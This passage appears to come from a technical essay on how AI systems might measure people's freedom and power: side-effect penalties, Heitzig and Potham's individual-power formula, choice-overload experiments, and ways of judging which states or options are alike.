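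### Changes to the world and changes to what people can attain

The same dispute arises over side-effect penalties. In the blog post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, criticizes measures based on the state of the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world hugely but matter to no one, while losing one's keys is a tiny change that can matter a great deal. Turner concludes that impact is a change in how well agents can get what they want.

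Relative reachability can penalize a scratch on the underside of a table as much as a broken vase. Suppose a model records only whether the vase is intact and whether the table is scratched. An AI that permanently scratches the table can no longer reach two of the four states, so its penalty is 1/2. Breaking the vase incurs the same penalty. Turner considers weighting the states by how much people care about them, but regards this as a roundabout form of attainable utility.

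Ricardo Meneghin, in the comments, defends measures based on the state of the world. Meneghin argues that a useful AI does not represent every atom, so its model will already give weight to what matters. If people are important enough to the AI's plans that it might harm them, they will feature prominently in that model. This seems too optimistic, because the model would give weight to what matters for the AI's task, and the vase in the room is at risk because it doesn't matter for crossing the room.

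Another commenter, riceissa, objects that judging impact in Turner's sense requires detailed knowledge of human values and of the concepts people use. Without it, an AI would either do nothing to avoid causing harm, or make many mistakes. If researchers learned to give an AI this knowledge, it is unclear what a measure of impact would add.

Matthew Barnett replies that human values can be specified less accurately when an AI uses them to measure its impact than when it maximizes them. An AI that maximizes a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic, but one that uses slightly wrong goals only to measure its impact might still be safe. Barnett cites Turner and colleagues' finding that the right goal need not be among those used to measure impact. Turner agrees and adds that the post explains why people find things important, not what to build.

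The evidence for Barnett's reply comes from small grid worlds such as Box. A box stuck in a corner obstructs many goals, so almost any list of goals will reflect the loss. Rough goals are less useful for deciding which differences matter. Random reward functions over individual items ranked menu A above menu B because they gave seat colour as much weight as the choice of vehicle.

John Wentworth points out a further difficulty: people value things as they believe them to be. Some people, for example, care about the happiness of ghosts. If an AI protects the value that people expect to attain, it has a reason to preserve false beliefs. In Turner's example, a driver is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. The realization would lower the value the driver expects to attain, so the AI would have a reason to distract the driver. If the AI instead protects the value that people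 can really attain, someone has to decide what that means for people who care about ghosts, which don't exist.

### The designer's dilemma

A count that ignores a person's values includes options the person may not want, such as different seat colours, hidden scratches and avalanches. Excluding these requires some of the knowledge about values that designers hoped to do without, and an error in that knowledge can leave an option unprotected. The better the AI understands what a person wants, the weaker the case for counting options instead of helping the person get it.

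Garnett proposes a compromise in which an assessment of freedom combines the number of options, their variety and their particular value. The number keeps some weight because any judgment of variety may be biased. Garnett does not say how to combine the three, and averaging number and variety would work badly. With Leinster and Cobbold's variety scores of 1.05 for menu A and 1.88 for menu B, menu B ranks higher only if variety gets more than about 86% of the weight. If menu A had 80 seat colours, variety would need about 99%. Enough seat colours will outweigh the bus and the bicycle whatever fixed weight the number gets. Using the number only to break ties between equally varied menus would avoid this.

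How much a designer needs to know also varies. To treat the eight trains as nearly one option, a designer needs to know that few people choose a train by its seats, but not whether this traveller prefers trains to buses. Garnett notes that people who disagree about which options are valuable often agree about how varied they are. For example, opponents and supporters of abortion can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion offers more variety than a choice between two packets of contraceptives.

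Garnett also imagines a dictator who at first permits only the activities the dictator values, and later permits a wide range of others. The dictator decides what counts as a wide range, but the citizens are still much better off. An AI that used its designer's categories could likewise protect many options the designer would never choose. It would be least reliable for people who categorize options differently from the designer, such as the traveller who wants a blue seat because it is in the quiet carriage.

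## Counting attainable goals instead of states

Many different states usually satisfy the same goal equally well. For example, a traveller who wants to be in town by noon doesn't mind what colour the seat is. Heitzig and Potham therefore count the goals a person could attain instead of the states they could reach. Their AI needs a list of possible goals, all weighted equally, but it doesn't need to estimate which of them the person has. This might let a designer ignore trivial differences between states without judging what is worth wanting.

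### The chance of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as the set of states in which the person has attained it. They require every state to belong to at least one goal in the goal family, which is the set of goals on the list, so the person has always attained something, even if it is only "being at home".

For each goal g, the AI estimates a chance C that the person would attain it if they tried. C is 1 if the present state s belongs to g. It is 0 if s does not belong to g and nothing more can happen. In all other cases,

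C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over what might happen, and the discount factor γ is below 1, so slower routes score a little less. If a bus gets through nine days out of ten, the journey takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, C is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81.

The average depends on how the person would act if they had goal g. Relative reachability assumes the best policy open to the AI, whereas C uses the person's likely behaviour, including mistakes. A bus stop that the traveller can't find lowers C, even if the bus runs reliably. Willy, who abandons his plans, has a lower chance of attaining his goals than Regina, although their menus are identical.

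Six conditions narrow the form of C but leave two functions open. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest version and call the choice pragmatic. Their conditions for combining the chances are stricter.

### Seven conditions and one formula

Individual power, I, combines the chances for all the goals in the family. Heitzig and Potham impose these conditions:

- Neutrality: only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to.
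- Monotonicity: power changes smoothly, and rises whenever any chance rises.
- Independence: if a goal has the same chance in two situations, that chance does not affect which situation offers more power.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Reliability: shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
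- Delay: multiplying every chance by the same discount never changes a ranking.
- Composition: if two parts of life don't affect each other, and each goal pairs an aim in one with an aim in the other, the power in the two parts adds up.

The first four conditions imply that the AI must apply some function f to each chance, add up the results, and then apply a second function F to the total. Reliability requires f to curve upwards, so that each further increase in a chance counts for more. Delay limits f to a positive power of the chance C, a negative power or a logarithm. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined at 0, the chance of an unreachable goal, so f must be C^ζ, and ζ must be greater than 1 for f to curve upwards.

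Composition settles F. If a traveller can choose freely among three vehicles and four restaurants, there are 3 × 4 = 12 combined goals. Totals multiply in this way while power has to add, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The result, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

If the person can attain any of k goals for certain and no others, the sum is k and their power is log₂ k. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of goals, they can attain any of four goals with probability 1/2. At ζ = 2 the sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as if they could attain only one goal for certain.

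Unlike the Hill number, this measure reflects the storm that cut the chance of reaching town by each of three vehicles from 0.9 to 0.1, because it adds up the chances. With ζ = 2, γ = 1 and "being at home" as a fourth goal, the sum falls from 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43 to 1 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.03.

Counting attainable goals also works for the example of the taxi driver who mishears one request in ten. Recording the driver's mistakes in the state raises empowerment but not individual power, provided the goals concern only which town the traveller reaches.

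Neutrality, monotonicity and independence serve much the same purpose here as Pattanaik and Xu's conditions did for menus, and when each goal's chance of being attained is 0 or 1, the result is again a simple count, this time of attainable goals. The doubt about independence therefore applies here too. If getting a blue seat and cycling are both goals in the family, being able to get a blue seat adds as much as being able to cycle, even when the traveller can already get a red seat.

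### Why the exponent might be 2

The exponent ζ sets how much the measure favours reliability. At ζ = 2, raising the probability of attaining a goal from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. An AI would therefore get 19 times as much credit for making a 90% reliable train service fully reliable as for creating a 10% chance of reaching a hospital.

Heitzig and Potham support ζ = 2 with a symmetry argument. Suppose one of eight outcomes will occur, and each outcome is a goal.

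- If the person can bring about any of them for certain, their power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- If the same outcome happens whatever they do, their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- If chance picks the outcome and the person has no influence, the sum is 8 × (1/8)^ζ, and their power is 3 × (1 − ζ) bits.

The coverage condition requires at least one goal that the person has already attained at the start, and with such a goal individual power can never be negative. If the goal is left out, it seems natural to give the person −3 bits in the last case, where nature has all the power, and this requires ζ = 2. The symmetry behind this argument disappears when the goal is included.

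If the person has no influence and the outcomes have probabilities p, the sum at ζ = 2 is Σp², which is Simpson's index from ecology. This makes 2 a convenient choice, but it isn't evidence that people value reliability to exactly that degree.

### How long a menu should be

An AI that maximized empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham prove that their AI would stop adding options at a certain number, because people make more mistakes when they have more options to choose from.

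Suppose each of k options attains a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. The sum is k × p^ζ. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best number of options is

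k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. A menu of 3 options gives a sum of 2.5, a menu of 19 gives 5.3, and a menu of 100 gives 2.8.

However, at β = 3 the best menu has 19 options, and a person choosing from it gets what they want only 53% of the time. Each extra option adds a goal that the person might attain, so the measure can rise even as mistakes become more common. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing jam but not for choosing medicines. A designer who wanted the person to succeed nine times in ten would need to set ζ to about 7, which would reduce the best menu to three options.

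The answer is also sensitive to β, falling to 6 options at β = 2 and rising to 54 at β = 4. The proof holds β fixed as the menu grows, but *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) cites evidence that choices become more random with more options. The formula already allows for some of this, since a longer menu has more wrong answers. But if β also fell, from 3 with a short menu to 2 with 19 options, the sum for 19 options would be 1.6, less than for the menu of three.

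How the options are grouped also changes the result. Suppose a shop has 64 items and β is 3. If the customer chooses from all 64 at once, the sum is 3.7. If the shop puts them on eight shelves of eight, and the customer is as good at picking the right shelf as at picking the right item from it, the sum is 19.4. The best number of options therefore depends on whether the customer chooses from all the items at once or picks a shelf first.

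Allowing for mistakes also gives the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In another example from Heitzig and Potham, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each further step discounts success by 1%. Without confirmation, the chance of attaining the goal is 0.89. If the AI asks once and starts again when the person does not confirm, the chance rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers the chance slightly because of the delay.

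### Experiments on choice overload

Psychologists have studied whether having many options makes people worse off. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe the best-known experiment, in which Iyengar and Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. When the table had 6 jams, 30% of the customers who stopped later bought a jar. When it had 24, 3% did. An attempt to repeat the study in a German supermarket found no such effect.

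Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect of the larger menu was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations, although individual results varied widely in both directions. The researchers also tested whether extra options help at first and then do harm, and found no sign of this pattern.

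A later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015), instead reports a significant overall effect after accounting for the circumstances that make overload more or less likely. Very short menus may also have drawbacks. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025), people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises seemed more likely to practise one than people offered a single exercise, and they were more satisfied with their decision.

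Heitzig and Potham's formula can fit mixed results, because β determines whether a longer menu helps. The table gives the sum at ζ = 2 for the average menu sizes in the 2010 meta-analysis.

| β | 7 options | 34 options | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 19 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 54 |

This fits one of the clearer findings of Scheibehenne and colleagues, that people with expertise or firm preferences tend to benefit from more options. Such people presumably have a higher β. Scheibehenne and colleagues also describe a study in which extra options reduced satisfaction only when the options were not sorted into categories, as the shelf example would suggest.

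But the experiments mostly measured whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were, not whether they got what they had wanted. The formula assumes that people know what they want and sometimes pick the wrong thing, while researchers on choice overload often used exotic jams and chocolates so that participants would have no settled preference. The evidence is therefore a reason to estimate β separately for each person and setting, but it does not support 19 or any other general figure.

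### A floor and a ceiling

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) relates individual power to empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory that follows. Goal revelation measures how much an observer who doesn't know the goal would learn about it by watching what happens.

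Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no trajectory satisfies two of them, and none is satisfied at the start. The last assumption reverses the coverage condition. After watching a trajectory, the observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it satisfied. If the person had goal g, this guess is right with probability at least C. Since C^ζ is never larger than C, the observer is right at least 2^I/N of the time on average.

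Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can remain about something they usually guess correctly. It turns the success rate into a minimum for goal revelation:

B = c × I + (1 − c) × log₂((N − 2^I)/(N − 1)), with c = 2^I/N

This applies when I is between 0 and log₂ N. The floor B rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

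The ceiling comes from the fact that a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The trajectory therefore can't contain more information about the goal than the person's actions carry into it, and empowerment is the most that any way of acting could carry. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a generous version of empowerment that covers the whole trajectory and lets the person react to events. Together,

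B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

If the taxi driver mishears one request in ten, the passenger has two goals, each attainable with probability 0.9. At ζ = 1, the floor, the revelation and the empowerment are all 0.53 bits. At ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.30 bits because the larger exponent discounts the unreliable driver more heavily. Empowerment is an upper bound on the floor but not on individual power, which is 0.85 bits here at ζ = 1.

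If empowerment is low, the floor and individual power must also be low. Both can still be low when empowerment is high, because the empowerment may come from switches that serve no goal. Similarly, revelation can be high even if the interface always delivers the wrong thing.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states across 1,000 random environments to check how closely the measures agree. In each state, a simulated person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and ζ was 1. Revelation never fell below the floor or exceeded empowerment.

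| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Individual power | 1.228 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 bits |
| Floor | 0.274 bits |

Perfect revelation would have given log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall came from random outcomes, and a small part came from pairs of goals with the same best action.

Each environment has 50 states. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%. Choosing states at random would produce a match only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. When the top states differed, their scores were usually close, since the state with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. That state also has the most individual power, because the floor rises with individual power.

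Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the simulation favours agreement because every outcome was a goal, so empowerment could not include useless outcomes. Agreement in the overall ranking of states also fell when they increased the number of actions and outcomes.

The floor also depends on the goals not overlapping. If a designer lists one attainable goal eight times, individual power is 3 bits, but nothing the person does can reveal which copy they wanted. For families with overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two averages:

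revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)), with q = K/N

P is how often people attain the goal they pursue, and K is the average number of goals that a trajectory satisfies. If people always succeed, P = 1. Eight separate goals then give K = 1 and a floor of 3 bits, while eight copies of one goal give K = 8 and a floor of 0 bits.

A company could estimate both averages from records of how people use its system, if it knew which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this as a way to monitor how much power people retain, but advise against training the system on the measure, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. This floor corrects for copies, but it too changes with the list of goals.

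### How finely someone divides the goals

Neutrality gives each goal on the list equal weight, so whoever writes the list can change the score by splitting or merging goals. The table shows a traveller's individual power on menus A and B under three goal families, assuming every journey is certain to succeed. It leaves out goals the traveller has already attained.

| Goals in the family | Menu A (eight trains) | Menu B (train, bus, bicycle) |
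|---|---|---|
| Reach town | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reach town by a given kind of vehicle | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Reach town by a given vehicle and seat colour | 3 bits | 1.58 bits |

Counting goals has the same partition problem as counting states, and it affects decisions about important things as well as seat colours. Suppose an AI can keep only one of two bus routes, and the family has one goal at the hospital, "see a doctor", and twenty at the shopping centre, one for each shop. The AI would keep the route to the shopping centre. If the designer merged the shops into a single goal, the routes would tie. In either case, neutrality rules out giving the hospital extra weight.

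Heitzig and Potham concede the point in an appendix, where they warn of distortion and manipulation because "some goals are individuated in much more variations than others" and some goals are much broader than others.

The problem becomes more serious with several people. To combine their power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is now over people, P is their combined power, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those who have least. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. This answers the complaint that an assistant can help its user at a bystander's expense.

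However, the AI will misjudge who has the fewest real choices if it divides some people's goals more finely than others'. Suppose two people have the same real choices, but the AI's list gives one of them 2 attainable goals and the other 16. Halving the first person's goals adds 1/2 to the sum, and halving the second person's adds 1/16. The AI would treat the same loss as eight times worse for the person whose goals it describes more coarsely.

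### Treating every state as a goal

The appendix offers a remedy, which is to make each state a goal of its own. Nobody then has to write a separate list, and the AI can calculate power one step at a time:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

Pr(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ next if they try. The 1 at the start stands for the present state, which the person has already attained.

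But the score then depends on how the model describes states. Suppose a traveller at home can reach town with certainty, and nothing happens after that. The table shows the effect of splitting "in town" into eight states, with γ = 1 and ζ = 2.

| How the model records the town | Sum | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Eight states, and the traveller chooses which | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3.17 bits |
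| Eight states, and chance decides which | 1 + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.125 | 0.17 bits |

The eight states might differ in seat colour, which the traveller can choose, or in the weather on arrival, which they can't. Recording seat colour inflates the score, as it did for empowerment. Recording the weather removes nearly all the value of going to town, although the traveller may not care about rain. Unlike empowerment, individual power can fall when someone adds detail to the states, because its exponent penalizes unreliable goals such as "in town, in light drizzle".

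The step-by-step formula also overcounts destinations when several routes lead to the same place. Heitzig and Potham explain that each goal is then a possible continuation of the trajectory rather than a destination. On the open grid with five possible moves, two steps lead to only 13 squares, but the formula gives a sum of 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 because it counts north-then-east and east-then-north separately.

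A year earlier, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) considered using single states as goals. They decided against it because they thought such goals were too specific for complex environments and expected the resulting family of goals to cause problems when someone refined the model.

The paper's experiment avoids the difficulty because its states are simple. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without guessing which square the person wanted. Counting squares is sensible when only location matters. The experiment does not show what would happen if the states also included the weather or the colour of the floor.

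The 2026 paper also mentions weighting the goals by how likely the person is to have them. Splitting "visit the shopping centre" into twenty goals would then divide its weight among them, so their total contribution would stay the same if all twenty were equally attainable. The AI would update these weights as it learned about the person, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could adjust how fast it learns to get anything between an AI that only preserves options and one that helps with the goal it infers. But the AI would then form beliefs about what the person wants, which the original measure was designed to avoid.

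## Where judgments of difference can come from

An AI that counts states or goals needs judgments about which of them are alike. Nobody can grade the similarity of every pair by hand, since 1,000 futures form 499,500 pairs. Formulas for diversity don't supply these judgments. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024), for example, leaves the similarity function to the user. The judgments could instead come from how the world behaves, from what a person can control, from a language model, or from people.

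### Same rewards, same futures

Bisimulation groups the states of a Markov decision process by what can happen next. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes a version in which two states belong together if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads into each group with the same probability. Because this definition refers to the groups themselves, an algorithm starts with all the states in one group and keeps splitting groups whose members differ.

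This solves part of the problem with the broken vase. If the only reward is for having an intact vase, every arrangement of shards earns nothing and leads only to other arrangements, so they form one group whether the model has one arrangement or 99. Similarly, arriving in town in a red seat or a blue one is the same if no later reward depends on the colour.

Exact matching is fragile, however. Suppose the bus from one stop gets a traveller to town 90% of the time, the bus from another stop does so 89% of the time, and otherwise the traveller is stranded. Being in town earns 1 point per step from then on, and being stranded earns nothing. Bisimulation separates the two stops as completely as it separates being in town from being stranded. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance:

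d(s, t) = max [c_R × |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T × K]

The maximum is over actions a, and r is the immediate reward. K is the least work needed to turn the next-state probabilities of s into those of t, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The constants c_R and c_T set the relative weight of immediate rewards and future states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a natural choice is c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9.

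The distance between being in town and being stranded then satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so it is 1. Turning one stop's probabilities into the other's means moving 0.01 of probability over that distance, so the stops are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 apart. Ferns and colleagues prove that the best obtainable values of two states differ by at most the distance between them divided by c_R, which is 0.009/0.1 = 0.09 here. The stops are worth 8.1 and 8.01 points, a difference of exactly 0.09.

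A designer could merge all states within some tolerance of a few chosen ones, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With the same constants, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of up to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers also derived a tighter limit, and the actual errors in their test on a 5 × 5 grid stayed below it.

The main limitation is that the merging depends on the choice of reward. If being in town earned nothing, all four states in the example would merge. A reward for being anywhere in town merges the hospital with the shopping centre. Requiring two states to match under many reward functions would keep more states separate, but with one reward function per state, none would merge and the designer would again have to write a list of goals.

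A popular version that learns from experience has a further problem, because it considers only the actions that the agent's policy takes and compares their average rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that it can assign a distance of 0 to two states where the agent acts differently, because the averages match. By the same formula, a traveller who picks at random between routes worth 0 and 1 could look identical to one who has a single route worth 1/2, although only the first traveller has a choice.

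They fix this by averaging the differences between rewards instead of taking the difference between average rewards. The state with two routes is then at least 1/2 away from the state with one. But it is also at least 1/2 away from itself, because two random picks between its routes differ half the time. In a similarity matrix built from this distance, an option would not count as identical to itself. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that one well-known learned version can collapse, which would make different states look alike.

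### Travel time

The time it takes to get from one state to another also gives a distance based on the world's behaviour, without needing a reward. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, use this distance to teach simulated robots a varied set of skills. Earlier methods maximized the mutual information between the skill and the resulting state, which favours skills that an observer can tell apart, however slight the difference. Robots trained this way often learned to hold slightly different poses.

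METRA instead assigns each state s a point φ(s), with the constraint that states one step apart are at most 1 apart as points. For a skill with direction z, the robot earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

at each step, so it does best by travelling far in that direction. The number of steps between two states does not depend on how anyone describes them, so repainting the room would not change it.

Travel time is a poor guide to importance, though. A hospital and the car showroom next door are a minute apart, while two branches of the same supermarket may be an hour apart. Since one step can break a vase, METRA places the intact and broken vase at most 1 apart. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that METRA's reward also falls to zero for repetitive movements, because the robot ends where it began.

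Related work allows the distance to differ by direction. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) uses

d(x, y) = −log E[γ^H]

where H is the number of steps from x to y under the agent's policy. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) designed this kind of distance to remain consistent in worlds with chance, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Converting it to a similarity with Z = e^(−d) gives E[γ^H], which is the reachability that Krakovna and colleagues use, except that theirs takes the best policy.

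With γ = 0.99, the similarity is 0.99 from the intact vase to the broken one and 0 in the other direction. Leinster and Meckes's theorem on maximum diversity requires a single value for each pair. Using the lower value would treat every irreversible change as a complete difference, even a scratch on the underside of a table, while using the higher one would treat breaking the vase as trivial.

### What an agent can affect

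Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study which details an agent learns to register when its only aim is empowerment. They divide the state into three parts:

- y is what the agent's actions can change, such as a traveller's location.
- w is what the agent can't change but which affects y, such as a rail strike.
- e is what the agent can't change and which affects neither y nor w, such as the colour of the sky.

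The agent learns a set of policies, called skills, while a network tries to infer from the starting state and a later state which skill the agent used. The more reliably the network could do this, the more influence the agent has. The researchers prove that at least one of the best sets of skills ignores e:

1. The agent's skill has no effect on e, so the later value of e alone reveals nothing about the skill.
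2. A skill could still react to e, for instance by taking the train only under a red sky. But suppose we find the later value of e for which the skills are easiest to tell apart, and make each skill always behave as it would on average when e ends at that value. The new skills ignore e and are at least as easy to tell apart.
3. The new skills may depend on the time, but an existing theorem shows that policies that don't depend on time can produce the same distributions of later states.

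The conclusion that the learned representation also ignores e rests on three assumptions: the agent uses the policies that depend least on the state, the network keeps only what it needs to infer the skill, and any value of e can eventually follow any other.

They tested this by adding random noise to three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, walking on four legs, and performing tasks in a kitchen seen through a camera. Varying the real state changed the representation roughly 1,000 or more times as much as varying the noise did. The representation stayed insensitive to noise even with much larger networks, so limited capacity does not seem to explain the result.

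The method produces two representations. The first groups starting states by what the agent can do next, and the second groups later states by how the agent could have reached them. Suppose chance decides whether a door is locked when the traveller gets to it. The traveller reaches "at a locked door" and "at an open door" in the same way, so the second representation merges them, while the first keeps them apart because they offer very different futures. The first representation merges two lifts that serve the same floors but have their buttons in a different order. Bisimulation would separate them because it compares the states one button at a time.

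If the controllable part of the world involves no chance and is sufficiently connected, the second representation separates every pair of states that differ in y or w. This is useful for an agent that doesn't yet know its task, but it also preserves every trivial thing the agent can control. If the traveller can choose a seat colour, red and blue remain different. The representation would also keep the pushable box in Klyubin and colleagues' experiment and the reading lamp that affects nothing else.

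The opposite error is to discard something important because nobody can control it. A traveller can't stop the rain but may care about getting wet. Bastankhah and colleagues limit their guarantee to rewards that don't depend on e. *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) had already distinguished between things an agent controls, things it can't control that still affect its reward, and distractions. To retain the uncontrollable things that matter, its method also learns to predict the reward, so like bisimulation it requires information about what the agent values.

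Ignoring what a person can't control, such as the weather, is less of a problem when counting their options than when judging how well their life is going, because they can't choose those things anyway. But the result depends on whose control the AI measures. If it measures its own, a robot that can't turn a page might learn to ignore which page is open, even though its owner is reading. And if a person gains a new ability, such as opening a door that was always locked, a representation learned earlier may not include what lies behind the door.

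### Sentences with the same meaning

Language models can compare futures that someone has described in words. The method that needs the least compute converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measures the angle between the lists. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) uses embeddings of state descriptions to measure the distance between a robot's states. This relies on the description neither adding nor losing information. In practice, someone has to decide which details to include, such as the seat colour.

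*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) observes that two skills can be distinct even if neither has a clear meaning. In its test, one model describes videos of each skill and another embeds the descriptions. By this measure, skills from the paper's method were about twice as diverse as those from the best alternative on two robots, and 28% more diverse on a third. Since models produced both the descriptions and the distances between them, the score does not show that people would see the same differences.

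A stricter test comes from semantic entropy, a measure of a language model's uncertainty. It samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds an answer to a group only if a model classifies the answer and a representative of the group as entailing each other. "She went by rail" and "She took the train" would pass. *HEDGE* (2025) notes that this takes much more computation than using embeddings, because the model has to process pairs of answers instead of processing each answer once.

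Mutual entailment handles paraphrase well but still separates options that differ only in trivial detail. "She took a train with red seats" entails "She took a train", but not the other way round, and does not entail "She took a train with blue seats", so Menu A would still have eight options.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a criterion better suited to counting options. It treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent. Most travellers who had seen one train on menu A would gain little from seeing the other seven, so for them the eight trains would also be equivalent.

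The table compares the tests on a model that records all three details. For bisimulation, the only reward is for seeing a doctor.

| Test | Red or blue seat | Hospital or showroom next door | Rain or sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Same | Different | Same |
| Travel time | Close | Close | Depends on how fast the weather changes |
| Control | Different, if the traveller can choose | Different | Same |
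| Mutual entailment | Different | Different | Different |
| Benefit to a user | Same for most people | Different | Different for someone who minds getting wet |

### Agreement with human raters

Several recent studies checked language models' groupings against human ones:

- In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), mutual entailment agreed with a human rater on about 80% to 89% of pairs of answers, depending on the model and the type of question.
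- *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged, and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.
- For *NoveltyBench*, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. The paper reports an accuracy of 79% in its main text and 71% in an appendix. Standard measures of text similarity did worse.

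At 79% accuracy, errors in comparing answers accumulate in a count. *NoveltyBench* compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches. If each comparison were wrong 21% of the time, independently of the others, eight trains that should form one group would form 1.9 on average, and three vehicles that should form three groups would form 2.4. Menu B would still have the higher average count, but its lead would shrink from 2 groups to 0.5.

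The undercount is worse for long menus, because each new option has more chances to be matched with another by mistake. With the same error rate, 100 completely different options would form only about 14 groups. Adding or removing a valuable option on a long menu would therefore hardly change the credit given to an AI relying on this count.

Human labels also vary with who gives them. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people rated how well the claims in each of 100 groups fitted together, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.44. After a third person settled the disagreements, a language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the combined human labels. A model can therefore agree with combined labels more closely than two people agree with each other, without reflecting either person's own judgment.

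### How people compare menus

The most direct evidence on menus comes from an economics study, *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Each participant compared 15 pairs of health insurance plans. The plans in each pair offered two imaginary patients different hospitals for a four-day recovery. Every hospital had one score for staff and one for comfort, and the choice of hospital did not affect the patient's health. Participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which patient had the better plan overall.

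| Larger menu compared with smaller | Larger gives more freedom | Larger is the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a hospital similar to those on it | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Adds a dissimilar hospital | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| Adds a very bad hospital | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| Has three mediocre hospitals instead of one excellent one | 68.5% | 15.9% |

The similar hospital scored 70 for staff and 90 for comfort, and the menu already had hospitals scoring 69 and 91, and 71 and 89. The number of people who thought it added freedom was almost as high as for a hospital with a quite different balance of staff and comfort. The researchers also matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 rules from the theoretical literature. When judging freedom, 68% of people best fitted rules that put the number of options first, including 38% who fitted Pattanaik and Xu's plain count. When judging which plan was better,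 only 16% fitted rules of this kind.

Variety made little difference to people's judgments of freedom even when the menus were the same size. One menu had two hospitals, the first with scores of 80 and 75 and the second with scores of 80 and 80. The other menu replaced the second hospital with one scoring 70 and 90, which made the pair more varied. Most people (62.6%) said the two menus gave equal freedom, and only 15.8% chose the more varied one.

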